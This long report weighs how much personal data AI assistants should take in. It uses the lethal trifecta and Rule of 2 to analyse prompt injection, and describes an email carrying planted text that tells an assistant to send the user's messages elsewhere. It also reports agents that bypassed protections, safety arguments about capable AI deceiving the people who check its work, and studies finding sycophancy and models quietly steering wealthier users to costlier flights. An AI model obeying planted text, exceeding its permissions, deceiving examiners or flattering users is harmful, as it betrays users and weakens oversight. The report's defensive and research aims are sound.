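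Suppose the assistant is looking through the inbox for Ana's address and comes across an email from a stranger. The email contains text, written for the assistant, asking it to collect the user's private messages and send them elsewhere. For this to work, the assistant needs access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any part of it stops the theft:

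- An assistant with no private data might still do something foolish, but it has no messages to give away.
- If it reads only text the user wrote or has checked, the stranger can't reach it.
- If it can't send anything, the planted text might distort what it tells the user, but the messages stay where they are.

The AEPD recommends a similar test called the Rule of 2. It began in browser security in 2021, and several groups, including Meta, have since adapted it for agents. Under the rule, an agent without further safeguards should do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled information, reach sensitive data and act automatically. For example, the AEPD says an organisation should not allow an agent that accepts email from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies by itself. One fix is to have a person approve each action.

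Limiting an assistant's access protects data even when nobody notices an attack. A filter has to recognise hostile text, which an attacker can keep rewording, but an assistant that never had access to ten years of messages can't leak them however the attack is worded. Wide input increases the risk because every new source adds private data, and most also add text that strangers can write.

For email, however, the rule is burdensome. An inbox contains both private data and text from outsiders, so any assistant that reads it already has two of the three ingredients and shouldn't send anything by itself. The user then has to approve every message, including the one to Ana. The AEPD warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, and someone who approves thirty messages a day may stop reading them.

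OpenAI's Dots partly follow the rule, since they are read-only while they look for ways to help. But the AEPD counts a change to an agent's long-term memory as an action, because planted text can stay there and take effect later. If a dot can add to its memory while read-only, an attacker might still be able to plant text there.

Agents also exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. Stan reports that the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used channels without authorization. Least privilege limits the harm here too, if something outside the agent enforces it. Telling an agent to stay out of an inbox is a much weaker safeguard than giving it no access. Engineers can withhold access in several ways.

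### An AI that knows little about people

The AI safety argument is that a very capable AI whose goals differ from those of its users might try to get its way by persuading or deceiving them, and it would do this better if it understood them well. So some researchers have asked whether it would be safer to build AI that knows little about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged the field to put more effort into designs that don't rely on models of human behaviour or preferences. Their main argument concerns checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people examine the design before building anything. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement and the design looks good, that is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has found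 what pleases the examiners. The examiners have the same blind spots as the model that shaped the design, so their approval is weaker evidence.

This applies to assistants on a small scale. If an assistant has no information about the user's tastes and recommends a restaurant based on price and distance, the user can judge those reasons fairly easily. An assistant that has read ten years of the user's messages can also infer which reasons the user tends to accept. The conflict of interest over Meta's planned sales fee would matter more for such an assistant.

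Hubinger (2020) described a more drastic form of the idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a system on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and keep it from learning about people. Even if the system ended up with the wrong goals, it would lack much of the knowledge it would need to deceive anyone. Hubinger also considered whether each proposal could compete with less cautious designs, and STEM AI looks weak on that test because it couldn't do work that depends on understanding people.

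In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed limiting an AI's task rather than its knowledge. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources. One might translate documents while another designs circuits, and no single system would need to pursue long-term goals of its own. A good translator needs broad knowledge of the world, including human life, but it can have that knowledge and still only translate. On Drexler's view, an assistant that reschedules a dinner could safely know a great deal about dinners, friendship and illness, as long as it stopped once the dinner was rescheduled.

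These three works are arguments rather than experiments. The best experimental evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of something comes from a different subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text, to decide which of these to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

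The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards. On test questions that stood in for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did little better than guessing, while their other abilities showed no measurable loss. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

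The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the context, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore keeps a model ignorant only until someone supplies the facts. This limit matters a lot for assistants, because even if a developer went to great trouble to train a model that knows little about people, a user could undo much of that work in a minute by connecting an inbox.

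Filtering out knowledge of people would be far harder than filtering out knowledge of biological weapons. Dangerous biology appears in a small and fairly recognisable set of documents, while knowledge of how people think appears in novels, court reports, customer reviews and nearly everything else people write. Kumar and Garrabrant saw this problem too, noting that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

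### Understanding people and competing with general agents

An assistant for daily life can't be a STEM AI, because it has to know that someone who asks it to move Friday's dinner doesn't want to eat at three in the afternoon, and that Ana would rather get an apology than a bare notice of cancellation. Many approaches to AI safety go further and have the AI learn what people want from what they say and do, because nobody can write down all their wishes in advance. An AI that understood people poorly might cause harm by following an instruction to the letter, even if it had no wish to manipulate anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant accepted that reasons like these make human models difficult to avoid, and asked for more research on avoiding them alongside the usual approaches.

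However, general knowledge of people is different from a file on one person. A model can know that people undergoing medical treatment are often tired without knowing that Ana is ill. For an assistant, the safety argument holds mainly in a weaker form, in which the model understands people in general but has few facts about the particular people it might influence. This gives up most of what Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for, since a model with a good grasp of human psychology could still mislead the people who check its work. Having few facts about a user does make it harder for the model to tailor an argument to that person's fears and debts, but none of these proposals includes a measurement of how much harder.

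The other reply is that confined systems will lose to less confined ones. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen considered the suggestion that people should build only tools, which give information and leave the action to humans. He expected agents to win for two reasons. They are worth more money because they act faster, without waiting for a person. They also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to read, what to compute and which experiments to run learns more than one that takes what it is given. The second reason applies directly to input scope, since an assistant that decides which messages to open may well learn to do its job better than one given three fixed items.

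The quick adoption of Muse shows that part of this forecast has held up. But Gwern's argument is much more about what people will build than about whether they should. An agent also doesn't have to be wide in every respect. It could choose freely among the sources relevant to Friday's dinner and have no access to anything else.

A company also loses little ground by giving up data if its rivals have to give it up too. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, announced the result of its talks with them about agents. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools drew from people's private messages, but committed not to after the regulator told them that such training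 breaks the GDPR. The commitments cover only training, however, so an agent with permission to read an inbox can still do so.

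## The case for judging each flow of information by its setting

The Irish commitments restrict one use of private messages but not others. Supporters of the third position think most privacy questions should be settled this way. They care less about how much an assistant takes in than about who passes each piece of information to whom, and on what terms.

The idea of judging each flow of information by its setting comes from Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an article about surveillance in public, including closed-circuit television and shoppers' loyalty cards. Dividing information into private and public gives someone filmed in the street little reason to object, since any passer-by could have seen them. Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and privacy, argued that every setting, even a street, has its own norms about information, and that surveillance is wrong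 when it breaks them. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medical care, where a patient can appropriately discuss their physical condition but not their salary. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, wrote that people care most that information flows appropriately, not simply that it is restricted.

### Five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of personal information by five parameters. When Ana writes to the user about her illness, they are:

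- the sender (Ana)
- the recipient (the user)
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about (also Ana)
- the type of information (health)
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information passes (in confidence, between friends)

Changing even one parameter can break a norm of the setting and make the flow improper. The transmission principle is the easiest to overlook. People in the street can usually see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a video camera. Defenders of the camera may say that anyone walking past could see the same people. Nissenbaum would say that the flow has lost a condition of reciprocity, though the type of information is the same.

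### Judging the norms themselves

Nissenbaum's theory has a second stage that compares the new flow with the established one. Without it, the theory would rule out every useful departure from custom and give no grounds for criticising a bad custom. The comparison covers first who gains and who loses, then wider values such as fairness, autonomy and free speech, and finally which flow better serves the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she regards them as a compromise that society has already reached.

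When weighing people's interests doesn't settle whether information should be shared, the purposes of the setting can. For example, a patient wants to keep a diagnosis private, and an employer wants to hire healthy staff. If patients expect employers to learn their diagnoses, some will lie to their doctors or avoid them, which undermines medicine by putting their own and other people's health at risk. The same reasoning can also support sharing a diagnosis against the patient's wishes, such as when a report to public health officials helps contain a disease.

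The setting of Ana's message is friendship, which depends on people being able to confide in each other. An assistant that quietly avoids scheduling on Thursdays because of her treatment arguably supports that. If it added her illness to an advertising profile, she would have good reason to stop confiding in the user.

### Three questions about Ana's illness

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a checker that examines what an AI agent is about to send and can apply any one of three rules. Under the first, it checks whether a fact identifies someone other than the user. Under the second, it checks whether the task could be completed without that fact. Under the third, which is based on contextual integrity, it checks whether it is appropriate for the user to share this fact about this person with this recipient, through this channel and for this purpose.

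Suppose the assistant, while moving Friday's dinner, finds the message in which Ana mentions her illness. A mutual friend is also coming to the dinner. The assistant could pass the fact that Ana is ill to any of three recipients:

| Recipient | Does the fact identify someone? | Is it necessary for the task? | Is it proper for this recipient to have it from this sender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant | Yes, Ana | No, the restaurant needs only the new booking details | No, Ana told a friend in confidence |
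| The mutual friend | Yes, Ana | No, the friend needs only the new date | Only if Ana has told the friend or would want the friend to know |
| The user, as a reminder | Yes, Ana | No, though the user might choose a worse evening without it | Yes, Ana told the user herself |

Whether the fact identifies Ana doesn't depend on who receives it, and in this example neither does whether the task requires it. A strict version of either rule would stop the assistant from reminding the user of something Ana herself told the user. Only the question of what is proper distinguishes that reminder from a message to the restaurant. Someone who will accept very little risk of a bad evening could say that the assistant needs the fact to choose a date, but it still wouldn't need to tell the restaurant.

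If the user asks the assistant to explain to the friend why Thursday won't work, the illness becomes necessary to the task, but Ana may still not want the friend to know about it. Her shellfish allergy is health information too, but the restaurant should have it.

A message can be improper even if a rule against sharing identifying facts, such as names and account numbers, would allow it. In one of Wang and Zhang's test cases, a user's father asked her on a shared chat channel how her day was going. The checker rejected the agent's reply because it addressed him as "Dad", which would have revealed to everyone else on the channel that they were related. This is probably stricter than most families would like.

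### Wide access without free use

Nissenbaum doesn't regard collecting information as wrong in itself. An assistant could in principle read a whole inbox if every resulting flow of information, including the flow to the company running the assistant, fitted the norms under which people wrote the messages. When Altman answered the worry about surveillance by saying that users would control access, he left out the people who write to them. On Nissenbaum's theory, a user who changes a setting doesn't thereby make it proper for the assistant to tell the restaurant about Ana's illness.

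Supporters of confinement rely on necessity. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, shares the worry about collectors that name purposes as broad as "help with my life", but on her theory the purposes that count are those of the setting, such as friendship or medicine, whatever the company's terms say. Her approach is also more permissive in small matters than a strict rule of necessity, which would delete the harmless remark "Ana is looking forward to it" from a note to the mutual friend.

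Consent matters less under this approach than in much privacy law, because it is only one possible transmission principle. A mortgage applicant may sign a waiver that lets a credit bureau send a report to the bank, but the waiver doesn't make the report available to everyone. Tax authorities can require people to reveal their earnings without their consent. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies cannot fix a system that relies on people understanding every relevant fact when they agree.

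The theory also covers what an assistant infers, which a limit on what it opens can miss. The American retailer Target used customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that customers may accept a shop knowing what they bought but not that they are pregnant, and that the shop's ability to work this out doesn't justify doing so. Likewise, an assistant that infers Ana's illness from her cancelled dinners is handling health information.

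### When there are no settled norms

No old custom covers what an always-on agent may do with a friend's messages. Nissenbaum would start from the closest existing practice and revise its norms as the differences become clear. She gives the example of the telephone, which introduced operators who could listen to calls. Revising norms can take decades, and the US Supreme Court, which allowed wiretapping without a warrant in 1928, did not reverse its position until 1967. Federal law lets a phone company's staff intercept calls where this is necessary to provide the service or protect the company's property, which Nissenbaum considers a brilliant compromise. A similar rule might let an assistant read Ana's message in order to move the dinner, but not to build a profile of her.

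It isn't always clear which existing practice is the closest match for a new one. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis discusses Nissenbaum's comparison of a search engine with a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. He points out that his local library asked to see his driving licence before issuing a card for his son. By the same comparison, Google could demand identification before every search. An AI assistant might resemble a private secretary, who opens all the post, or a postal service, which opens almost none of it.

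Nissenbaum has since accepted that some new practices have no useful precedent. For these, she would describe the flow by its five parameters and then directly consider the interests, values and purposes involved. This avoids bad analogies, but it makes the result depend almost entirely on value judgements.

### Unjust norms and gradual change

A norm may have lasted because it suits powerful people. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call her trust in established norms naive, and she relies on the second stage to expose the bad ones. For example, the custom of not asking colleagues what they earn can help an employer hide unequal pay. The second stage could show that this custom is unfair, but only if someone starts the inquiry. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, whom Diamantis quotes, objects that a technology can reinforce an injustice without breaking any established norm, so people applying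 the theory may never notice it.

Norms can also change too gradually for anyone to object. Diamantis expects companies to change their practices in small steps, with each new practice becoming the standard for judging the next once people are used to it. An assistant might read only subject lines this year, read whole messages next year, and keep a profile of every contact the year after. A fixed rule, such as deleting messages once the task is finished, would be harder to erode step by step. Nissenbaum hopes that social settings are robust enough to prevent such gradual change, but she offers no mechanism to guarantee it.

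### Data that pile up

A theory about flows is less useful for data in storage. Suppose an assistant has kept ten years of messages and used them all properly. A thief could still steal them, a court could demand them, or another company could buy the assistant's maker. Under the theory, the theft is wrong because the messages flow to an improper recipient, but that is little help to Ana afterwards. The court's demand might be proper, since Nissenbaum gives a warrant as an example of a transmission principle. Ana could still reasonably wish that the assistant had kept no record of her illness.

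Nissenbaum has a partial reply. She argues that ten people who each see one of a shopper's trolleys are different from one company that records all ten trips, so the theory gives grounds to object to building up a record in the first place. A transmission principle could also include a time limit, such as deleting Ana's message after the dinner. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded by her collaborator Anupam Datta's suggestion that norms should also specify how the recipient may use the information. Otherwise, one company can buy another and acquire data that the two could not have exchanged. Wang and Zhang's question already includes a purpose.

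Limiting an AI to the data its task needs still leaves less for thieves to steal or courts to demand. This limit can be combined with judging each flow by its setting. Kochar and colleagues, for example, want minimisation as the default and use contextual integrity to help set the boundaries.

Raw sensor data present a different problem, because people have norms about illnesses and salaries but none about a mouse click, a set of coordinates or a 42-second pause while someone edits an email. Nissenbaum admits that her theory doesn't apply to such data until someone gives them a meaning. She replies that rival theories only postpone the difficulty, since their defenders must also explain why some data deserve protection and others don't. This is a fair reply to her rivals, but it doesn't help the maker of an always-on device decide what the device may record.

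### Who decides what is proper

Nissenbaum wants people who know a setting well, such as doctors or teachers, to help work out its norms. She and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin have also surveyed the public, using short invented cases that vary the parameters. A survey might well find that most people would object to the restaurant learning about Ana's illness. It would be less useful in the case of the mutual friend, because the answer depends on what Ana wants.

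Diamantis imagines a judge applying the theory to a dispute between an individual and a company. The judge must consider freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, with no ranking among them. Diamantis expects such an open standard to favour whoever can afford better lawyers, which is usually the company. Theories based on consent at least make some cases easy, because a company that never disclosed a practice has broken the rule.

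He doesn't claim that any rival theory would work better overall. As one remedy, he considers giving priority to one party's view of the setting, such as the view of the person the information is about. An assistant that was unsure about the mutual friend would then say nothing. But this would give up some of the balance Nissenbaum wants, since public health officials sometimes need to know what a patient would rather hide.

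Few disputes about an assistant's messages will reach a judge. In Wang and Zhang's checker, a language model decides whether the recipient has a legitimate reason to know something. In one test, a colleague asked on a public channel about a patient's appointment. The checker cleared the time of the appointment, then rejected a draft confirming the date because the channel was public, and the agent sent a refusal that didn't help the colleague. Each decision is defensible, but whoever trains and instructs such a model sets norms for everyone who uses it. With a commercial assistant, that is usually the company that stands to gain from the data.

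## How much an AI gains from knowing more

Supporters of wide input mostly assume that Ana's messages would help an assistant a lot. Researchers have started to measure how much such information helps an AI, though often with invented people and short tasks.

The question is older than AI assistants. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega et al., 2020) tested how well recommender systems, which suggest things like films, work with less of each person's history. It found that recommendation quality need not fall much on average, but could fall more for some users than for others. Later experiments, including the one in which GPT-5 could do without most of the personal details in people's conversations, also found that much of the data was unnecessary. All of these experiments started with all the data and removed some. Newer studies start with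 a model that has no information about a person and add facts, which is closer to what happens when a user connects an inbox.

### Advice with and without the facts

In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) invented 10 people and 30 requests for advice on subjects such as health, money, parenting and careers. Five language models answered the requests, first knowing nothing about the person and then with a short summary of their age, situation, roles and health. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the answers, using the researchers' notes on which facts ought to matter for each request.

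The summary raised the average usefulness of every model's advice by 0.2 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale and made harmful advice less common. With Llama 3.3, for example, harmful advice fell from 19% of answers to 13%. But the models also made things up more often, in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, compared with at most 1% without the summary. They also mentioned fewer of the relevant facts they were missing, so a model given someone's age and illness may answer as if it had been given the rest.

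Litvak and Liu then gave the models only a list of what they didn't know, without any facts. The list had six headings, covering the person's body, time pressures, practical consequences, history, roles and feelings, each marked "unknown". In all five models, this reduced harmful advice by more than the facts had. With DeepSeek V3, harmful advice fell from 16.3% to 2%, compared with 10% when the model had the facts. With Qwen3, the reduction was much smaller, from 14.3% to 10.3%.

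So part of the harm that seems to come from missing information actually comes from models answering too confidently, and a developer can reduce it without collecting more data. But unlike the facts themselves, the list did little to make answers more useful. Two of the models scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower with it, probably because they asked questions when they could have answered.

One example shows why people might disagree about these scores. An imaginary 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer asks for help with a letter telling his doctor he has decided to refuse recommended vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 mentions the cancer and writes the letter when it is given only the facts. When it is also given the list, it holds back the letter and asks whether his oncologist has given an opinion. The researchers count this as safer and more useful, but a man who has made up his mind might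 just find it annoying.

### Asking the user

An assistant could also ask the user for the facts it lacks. Litvak and Liu tested this with Claude Sonnet 4. Whenever the model asked a question, a program looked up the answer in the imaginary person's profile, and the model then gave its advice again.

With neither the list of unknowns nor the facts, the model scored 3.22 for usefulness. It scored 3.72 when it had the facts from the start, and 3.51 when it started with only the list and had one round of questions. Asking therefore achieved more than half of the usefulness gained from having the facts at the start, and nearly all of the gain in calibration, meaning how well the advice matched the information available.

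This is good evidence for a narrow assistant that asks questions, at least when someone wants advice. The user supplies the facts one at a time, for a purpose they can see. The program always replied, but real users might ignore the questions or give up on the assistant. Asking also can't help with a problem the user hasn't noticed, such as the clash between Ana's treatment and the dinner.

Giving the models enough facts did not stop them from inventing things. In a further test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a growing share of five of the profiles, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. Even with facts covering all six headings, the model made things up more often when they came as a plain list than when they were grouped under the headings.

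### Weeks of use and a brain sensor

Studies with real people are rarer and smaller. Xu, Jones and colleagues (ACM *CUI '25*, 2025) gave 14 people a chatbot that took account of their goals and circumstances, to use for two to four weeks while pursuing their New Year's resolutions. The participants took up many of its suggestions and had more success with their goals in the first week. But the researchers wanted to explore how people would use such a chatbot, and they did not compare it with a version that lacked the personal context.

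According to Talebirad and colleagues, who discuss the same study, participants who told the chatbot more about their circumstances got more specific and relevant suggestions. This fits the case for wide input, but the keenest participants may have both shared more and put more effort into getting good suggestions. Some people stopped engaging after the chatbot got things wrong, and others held back because they worried about privacy or didn't like to criticise it. Participants also shifted from wanting ideas about what to do towards wanting help with planning, tracking and motivation, so the most useful facts in week one may not have been the most useful in week three.

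Another experiment in the ACM proceedings compared NeuroChat, an AI tutor, with an ordinary chatbot. NeuroChat measured students' brain activity with sensors and adjusted its explanations when their attention changed. The 24 participants were more engaged with NeuroChat, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term. A company could truthfully advertise the higher engagement without mentioning the learning result.

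In the other experiment, Cox and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that presented itself either as a companion who remembered them or as a stranger each time. When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. Some found the companion intrusive unless they had first got used to it by discussing less sensitive facts. If an assistant remembers everything, its users might therefore tell it less about what matters most to them.

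### Listening in the clinic

Clinical scribes provide firmer evidence about continuous listening because researchers have assigned them to doctors at random. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties spent two months with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or no scribe. Compared with no scribe, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5%, while DAX made no significant difference.

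Those figures cover all the doctors' visits, but the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of them. If Nabla's whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, notes for those visits took roughly a third less time. Doctors in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so somebody still had to check the notes.

A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin received no money from the software company, according to *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). It included 66 clinicians over 24 weeks and used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies*, 2026). The clinicians became less exhausted and disengaged and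 spent less time on notes, but Consultant360 reports no significant improvement in how fulfilling they found their work.

Less rigorous studies found much larger effects. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes reduced documentation time by 69.1% in simulated consultations. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no comparison group. An observational study of five American academic institutions, summarised in ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026), found that scribes saved 13 to 16 minutes per eight-hour session. The smaller numbers are a sounder basis for using scribes to argue for wide input.

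Saving time may not be the main benefit of AI scribes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of AI tools in health care. Clinicians with scribes reported less exhaustion, although the two studies whose time measurements the reviewers could combine showed no significant saving. The scribe users were volunteers who had adopted the tools early, and less enthusiastic colleagues might benefit less. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-institution study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the reductions in burnout found elsewhere. Perhaps doctors prefer talking to a patient without typing.

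These trials support wide sensing within a set task. They compare having an AI listen and write the notes with having the doctor write them, and the doctor hears the whole consultation either way. None of them tests the effect of also letting the AI read ten years of the patient's records, or of leaving the microphone on between appointments. The trials mostly measure benefits to clinicians, though the information comes largely from patients. The five-institution study did not assess the quality of the notes or patients' health outcomes.

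### Taking the user's side

An assistant that knows someone well might become too eager to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models 10 accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

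A model counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. The researchers then added a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from the two weeks of conversations. The rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

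Knowing more about the user can't fully explain the increases. When the same three models received the full conversations, which contained everything in the profiles and more, their rates rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. Neither the profiles nor the conversations significantly changed GPT 5.1's rate, so developers may be able to avoid the problem, although that rate was already 41% with no context.

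Litvak and Liu found the opposite. Their models became less sycophantic when given facts about the person, but the two studies measured different things. Litvak and Liu counted an answer as sycophantic if it supported the user's plan without raising critical missing information. Knowing that a man has had cancer gives a model a reason to question his plan to refuse vaccines. In a quarrel over who was rude at dinner, knowing that the user is a stressed student supplies an excuse but doesn't help the model judge who was right.

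Accurate knowledge of a person can also lead a model to tell them what they already think. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Giving the models the students' conversations made no difference on average. But when a model could correctly infer a student's views, its explanations moved about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to them on a four-point scale. This is not much use to someone who wants to understand the other side, though some readers would call it good personalisation.

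Jain and colleagues also filled the models' context with conversations about facts and writing tasks that contained nothing about the user and were as long as the students' own. Even this irrelevant text raised the rate of sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama produced nonsense when given 55% of these texts and 38% of the real conversation histories, so the researchers had to leave those cases out. Stronger models may handle long contexts better, but most of an inbox is irrelevant to any given task.

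Old facts can also mislead an assistant. Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh (2025) argue that context a user gave for one conversation may no longer apply a day or even an hour later. One remedy is to keep the archive but load less of it. Talebirad and colleagues cite a test on machine-learning engineering tasks in which a system that loaded its memory in stages did better than one that loaded it all at once. This supports giving an assistant facts as they become relevant, though the system still had the full archive to draw on.

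### Dearer flights for richer users

The studies so far concern what an AI tells people. When it also chooses what they buy, it can act on guesses about them that they never see. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), 13 models recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes to 32 imaginary users, choosing from a fixed set of 200 options for each type of purchase. The users all had the same name, and their requests gave no hint of their income. They differed only in the personal information the models could find in a profile or an inbox.

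Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For flights from Denver to Chicago, the average price gap between wealthy and poor users was $92 with GPT-5.5 and $198 with Claude Opus 4.8, which had the largest effect overall. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, wealthy users' flights cost $85 more on average and poor users' flights $51 less.

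Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users could be good service, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a direct flight in a better seat and a poor one may be glad not to see it. It is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In most cases the models didn't mention that a cheaper flight was available. Setting a maximum price worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

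The models could do this without a salary figure, because they could infer wealth from emails about investments or debts. With only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model that can open only a few emails goes straight to the financial ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 97% of trials, while a full inbox dilutes the financial information with other messages. Limiting the number of messages can therefore widen the gap if the AI chooses which ones to open.

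Blocking the financial part of the profile cut the flight gaps from $74–$198 to about $10–$20. Blocking other parts mostly did not help. When the researchers hid employment details from GPT-5.5, its insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. They conclude that minimisation alone is not enough, which is true if minimisation means hiding one category at a time. But booking the cheapest flight requires no personal emails, and an assistant given only the request and the list of flights would have had no information about wealth to act on.

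### Ana's dinner, one source at a time

The value of a source depends on what the assistant already has. Suppose again that Ana's bad day is equally likely to be any of the five weekdays, and that the assistant proposes one evening. If it picks her bad day, she says so nine times out of ten and otherwise accepts out of politeness. Her message about the treatment is up to date and shows which day is bad. The rest of the inbox contains nothing useful for this dinner, but the assistant misreads something there in 4 cases out of 100 and moves the dinner to the wrong evening. These figures are illustrative.

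| Source added | Chance that the evening suits Ana | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, address and booking | 80% | Starting point |
| Ana's reply to the proposed evening | 98% | +18 points |
| Her message about the treatment | 100% | +2 points |
| The rest of the inbox | 96% | −4 points |
| A microphone in the kitchen | 96% | None |

The 4% is close to the lowest rate at which the models Litvak and Liu tested made things up when they had facts about the person. Those tests covered advice rather than bookings, and many invented facts wouldn't harm a dinner booking, so the real loss might be much smaller. There might even be a gain if the AI learned from the inbox that Ana can't stand the restaurant.

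The order in which the assistant gets the information matters more than the exact figures. If it reads the message about the treatment before it writes to Ana, the message adds 20 points and her reply adds nothing. A company that tested access to messages on an assistant that never asks questions would report a gain of 20 points, even though the same access would add only 2 points for an assistant that asks first.

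A supporter of wide input could reply that one dinner is the wrong test. A two-point gain might be worth having across a thousand tasks, and in some of them the AI would have nobody to ask. But the errors would also recur across those tasks, and the example can't show which effect would be larger.

### The trial nobody has reported

To find out, researchers would have to give the same people the same tasks while varying how many sources the assistant can use. Talebirad and colleagues have proposed a trial along these lines but have not yet run it. Each participant would supply real tasks, such as scheduling or planning, with results that someone could check. The same model would attempt each task under five conditions:

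- no personal information
- a fixed profile
- the user's recent notes
- records of their calendar or behaviour
- the profile, notes and records together

Another condition would add irrelevant text of similar length, to separate the effect of useful facts from the effect of having more to read. Varying the amount of access in finer steps could also show whether performance keeps improving, levels off after a few sources, or jumps when one source is added. The case for wide input depends on performance continuing to improve. If it levelled off early, an assistant with fairly narrow access could get most of the benefit.

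Existing studies cover only parts of this question. Priyanshu and colleagues varied the AI's access in detail, but their users were imaginary and can't say whether the more expensive flight was worth it. Jain and colleagues used real people's histories, but the test questions were about other people's quarrels. Usage figures from Muse or Dots wouldn't answer the question either, because people decide which accounts to connect, and those who connect the most may have the most to gain.

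Unrequested help would be the hardest part to test because there is no set task to score. Researchers would have to count how many clashes an assistant caught before the user noticed them and how often it interrupted people unnecessarily.

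## Whether an agent with wide access keeps to what the task needs

An assistant with permission to open ten years of messages could read one line and leave the rest alone. Supporters of wide input rely on this kind of restraint when they propose to control what an AI does rather than what it takes in. An agent can fail by opening records it doesn't need, or by opening the right ones and then telling the wrong person what they contain. Researchers know more about the second failure because a sent message is easy to inspect.

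### Five models with an inbox, a chat and a calendar

Wang and Zhang built the privacy checker that flagged "Dad" as part of a larger test. They adapted 389 of the 493 invented scenarios in PrivacyLens, an earlier test of whether language models respect privacy norms, into tasks for an agent. PrivacyLens gives the model a prewritten record of the steps so far, whereas the new test requires the agent to navigate six working programs itself. The programs are for email, direct messages, team chat, calendars, social media and shared documents. The researchers filled them with invented records and reset them after every task.

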